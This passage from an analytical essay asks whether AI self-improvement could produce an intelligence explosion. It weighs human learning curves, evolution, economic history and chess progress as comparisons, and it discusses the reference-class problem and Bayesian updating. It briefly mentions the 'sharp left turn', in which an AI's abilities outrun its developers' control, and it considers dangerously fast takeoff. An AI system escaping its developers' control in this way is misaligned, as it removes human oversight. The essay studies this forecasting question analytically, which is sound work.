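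The point that the human brain stays constant is stronger, because it gives a specific reason why a curve measured on people might not describe a system that can redesign itself. But it doesn't establish how much a redesign would yield, and better learning algorithms could prove as hard to find as better drugs.

### How AI systems differ from people

A developer can copy a trained model in minutes, whereas people, as Yudkowsky points out, must start from scratch in every generation. A person takes two decades to educate, and most of what they know dies with them. Copying removes much of the burden of knowledge, which suggests higher returns than people get. But copies also share blind spots. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, a second identical robot finds almost nothing that the first one missed.

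Running many copies at once therefore helps less than the number of copies suggests. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum and had four strong players advising them. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that human brains combine badly because speech carries so little information, and that closely connected machines could do better. One game is weak evidence, especially since the crowd chose its moves by vote. We don't know how large λ is for AI, but if it is 0.5, a million copies make progress only a thousand times as fast as one.

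Thinking faster is more valuable than adding researchers, because some steps have to follow others. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can analyze one experiment before planning the next, but ten researchers who all start at once have to plan their experiments without each other's results. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

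He estimates a much smaller benefit than these figures suggest. If AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but could run no new physics or biology experiments, he guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. He guesses that making their computers 1,000 times as fast instead would speed up progress at most fivefold. The first guess implies a λ of about 0.57, since 1,000^0.57 is about 50. Speed alone would then sustain acceleration only if β were below 0.57, so even someone who expects an explosion has to assume that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly.

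A developer can edit an AI learner directly by changing a network's size, its structure or the rule by which it learns, and human learning has no counterpart to this. Yudkowsky expects better mental algorithms to matter more than speed, size or numbers, because no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. Direct editing favours higher returns than human learning curves suggest, but the evidence on how much higher is poor. Developers mostly change the training and run it again, because a trained network has no labelled parts that an engineer can improve one by one. The agents that have rewritten their own code changed only the scaffold around a fixed language model.

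Dependence on experiments, however, supports the comparison with human learning. An AI system doing research has to wait for a training run just as a person does, and limited compute constrains both. The delay would limit a system that thinks very fast more than it limits a person, because experiments would take up nearly all of the system's time.

Most of these differences increase the amount of research effort an AI project can supply. Only editing the learner and escaping the burden of knowledge would change how much improvement each unit of effort produces. Human learning curves are evidence about improvement per unit of effort, so they remain relevant even if AI systems can work in far greater numbers and much faster.

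### The time each generation takes

Efficiency can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds of the feedback loop happen before then. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this requires the time per round, which he calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the sum of all the generation times is finite.

Suppose the first generation takes a year. If each one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If instead the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, the total time grows without limit, and only 82 generations finish within five years. Ord proves that growth on this second schedule stays finite at every date, however much each generation adds. The proof also shows that growth on a schedule that shrinks only slightly faster reaches infinity in a finite time,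 even if the gains keep shrinking, as long as they add up without limit.

The time between AI generations can shrink, though probably not to zero, whereas human researchers need a roughly fixed number of years of education. Ord lists feedback loops of very different lengths. For example, inventing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, designing better training takes months, and rewriting a scaffold takes seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower ones keep up.

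A minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth, but progress could still become dangerously fast. Suppose a project's first generation takes six months and doubles efficiency. If each later generation also doubles efficiency and takes 10 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month, the project reaches that minimum after a little over four years. Efficiency then doubles every month, which is about a 4,000-fold increase per year, until some other limit stops it. Growth at this stage is exponential, at six times the original rate. Ord expects something like this sequence, in which growth accelerates, settles into a faster exponential, and eventually plateaus. He adds that AI progress at ten times its present speed would be hard to manage even if the growth rate never rose again.

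This result also limits what we can conclude from any measured curve, because whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future of the process. A return above or below 1 over a short stretch is evidence about that stretch, but only weak evidence about the rest.

### Rival comparisons

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to a new one. Individual human learning is only one possible reference class for AI self-improvement. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated several other reference classes at length on a blog in late 2008, and Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, continues the argument.

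| Comparison | Pattern of growth | What did the improving |
|---|---|---|
| Individual practice | Gains shrink with each trial | The same brain throughout |
| Research fields | Steady progress from fast-growing effort | More people, with better tools |
| World economy | Exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate | More people and capital |
| Human evolution | Large gains without an obvious slowdown | Natural selection |
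| Chess programs | Steady gains in Elo rating from fast-growing computing power | Human programmers and faster chips |

None of these processes improved the system doing the improving in the way a self-improving AI would. The economy comes closest because it reinvests what it produces, but its workers' brains stayed the same.

Hanson prefers the history of economic growth as a comparison. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he counts four times growth became much faster: with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From the pattern of these jumps, he expects the next one to shorten the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. Hanson therefore expects growth to accelerate enormously, and his doubts about an intelligence explosion concern whether a single system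 would outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky objects that four cases can't support so precise a forecast, which seems fair.

Yudkowsky finds human evolution more informative than human learning. He argues that getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which is the slowdown that strongly diminishing returns would suggest. If constant pressure from natural selection produced steady gains in intelligence, then intelligence grew at least in proportion to cumulative effort. That would put b at 1 or more, and a mind that used its own intelligence to improve itself would improve at an accelerating rate.

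Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. If extra thinking had been worth little, more efficient brains would have shrunk, because a smaller brain could do the same work on less food. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better mental algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. This is a good argument that returns did not collapse, but it doesn't give an exponent, since fossils don't show how efficient a brain was. Yudkowsky calls his own comparison of the three species "incredibly oversimplified", and he notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that the selection pressure for larger brains had faded.

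Some of the gap between people and chimpanzees may also come from a change that can happen only once. With language, knowledge began to build up across generations, and a species can't acquire that ability twice. The AI researcher Quintin Pope made this the centre of his case against the evolutionary comparison in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead of its developers' control.)

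Pope distinguishes evolution, which slowly adjusts the genome that sets up the brain and its way of learning, from the much faster learning each person does during life. For most of the past, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Human abilities rose sharply once culture allowed people to pass on what they had learned, so that it accumulated across generations. AI training adjusts the network itself and keeps the results, so Pope thinks it corresponds to learning within a lifetime, with no similar loss left to fix. On this view, human learning is a better guide to AI training than evolution is.

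Pope's account of why human progress suddenly sped up is convincing, but it fits AI training better than it fits today's agents. An agent whose weights stay fixed loses most of what it learns on a project unless it keeps good notes. A reliable way to preserve that learning could produce a one-time jump like the one Pope describes. Pope also treats AI systems that contribute to AI research as a separate route to fast progress, which his argument about evolution doesn't rule out.

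Chess programs seem to support the sceptics. A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that their Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines works the same way, with the speed of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence would grow over time T as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post describes this as plausible and asks those who expect an explosion to explain why it is wrong.

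One explanation is the rating scale, because the same ratings correspond to exponential growth in the odds of winning. Algorithms also made a large difference. Yudkowsky cites Deep Rybka 3, a program rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue despite using a fifth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson measured progress in computer chess as an efficiency and found a return to research of 0.8, which is below the threshold but more than twice the figure for Wright's aircraft.

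### Choosing a reference class

Different comparisons give different forecasts for AI, and Yudkowsky calls the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". Kurzweil put the future of AI in the same class as Moore's law, while Hanson put it in the same class as the rise of farming and industry. One participant in an online discussion classed it with beliefs in a coming new world, which had never proved right.

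Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, marathon runners and many others, each with its own death rate. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. His answer is to treat conditional probability as basic. We can state the chance that the man dies this year given that he smokes, or given that he smokes and runs, but he may have no single chance of dying that is independent of such conditions.

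A forecast about AI should therefore state its conditions. "Returns will diminish as they do for people who practise a task" and "returns will resemble those in other kinds of software research" are different claims, and a forecaster should not use data on the second to support the first.

The ideal reference class for AI self-improvement would be systems that do most of their own research and can copy themselves, but it has hardly any past members. Broader classes provide more data, but their members are less like self-improving AI.

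Forecasters often defend the broader classes by appealing to the "outside view". The term comes from psychology experiments, which found that people who plan a project in detail usually underestimate how long it will take, and do better if they ask how long similar projects took. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for cases like Christmas shopping, where this year is much like last year. He expects it to fail when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another.

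Yudkowsky borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas, who in the 1970s criticised forecasts that relied on an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The trade-off shifted when policy changed, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky argues that growth curves produced by human engineers would likewise shift if the engineers changed. Hanson answers that it is far too easy to invent new theories about things we can't observe, so we should rely on concepts that have already worked on familiar cases. Both warnings apply to predicting AI self-improvement. Human learning curves are well measured, but they may not hold when the learner is an AI. A model of the learner's inner workings might still hold, though there is little data to support one.

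Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*, that people should drop the term "outside view" and name the method they are using. He had seen the term used for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, drawing loose analogies and dismissing ideas that sound strange. The experiments on project planning support comparison with a class of similar past cases, but they give less support to the other methods. By that standard, "people meet diminishing returns, so AI will too" is an analogy, and its weight should depend on how far the same causes apply to both people and AI, not on the planning research.

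### How far a human curve moves a forecast

Evidence changes a forecast only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI self-improvement will accelerate and a 70 percent chance that it will slow down. She then learns that a person's practice curve flattens. She might put the probability of this finding at 98 percent if AI self-improvement will slow down, and still at 95 percent if it will accelerate, because practice does not redesign a person's brain or create more people.

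By Bayes' rule, the chance of acceleration becomes

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 0.294

The forecast has fallen by less than one percentage point. The table compares this drop with the effects of two other findings, again using invented probabilities and starting at 30 percent.

| Finding | Probability if AI accelerates | Probability if AI slows | Chance of acceleration afterwards |
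|---|---|---|---|
| A person's practice curve flattens | 95% | 98% | 29% |
| A person's practice curve does not flatten | 5% | 2% | 52% |
| Over three generations of AI, research gets harder faster than AI's contribution grows | 20% | 80% | 10% |

More learning curves of the same kind add little evidence because they are not independent. Ten independent curves would lower the forecast to about 24 percent. But if better methods become scarcer as people practise one skill, the same is probably true of other skills, so after seeing nine such curves we would be nearly certain to find the same pattern in a tenth.

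A measured exponent can be more informative than the mere fact that a curve flattens, if the forecaster thinks it might carry over to AI. Suppose she thinks acceleration is 30 percent likely and gives a 20 percent chance that AI research has the same return as aircraft production. Wright's exponent of 0.32 would rule out acceleration if the returns are the same and give her no reason to change her forecast otherwise, so her overall forecast falls to 24 percent. If she gave a 50 percent chance that the exponent carries over, her forecast would fall to 15 percent.

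How likely an exponent is to carry over to AI research depends on what people were improving and how. Pressing buttons under a row of lights has little in common with AI research, while work on image recognition is very similar because it also involved looking for better learning algorithms and testing them on computers. But the estimated return for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even a forecaster who was sure that it carried over would not know which side of the threshold AI research falls on.
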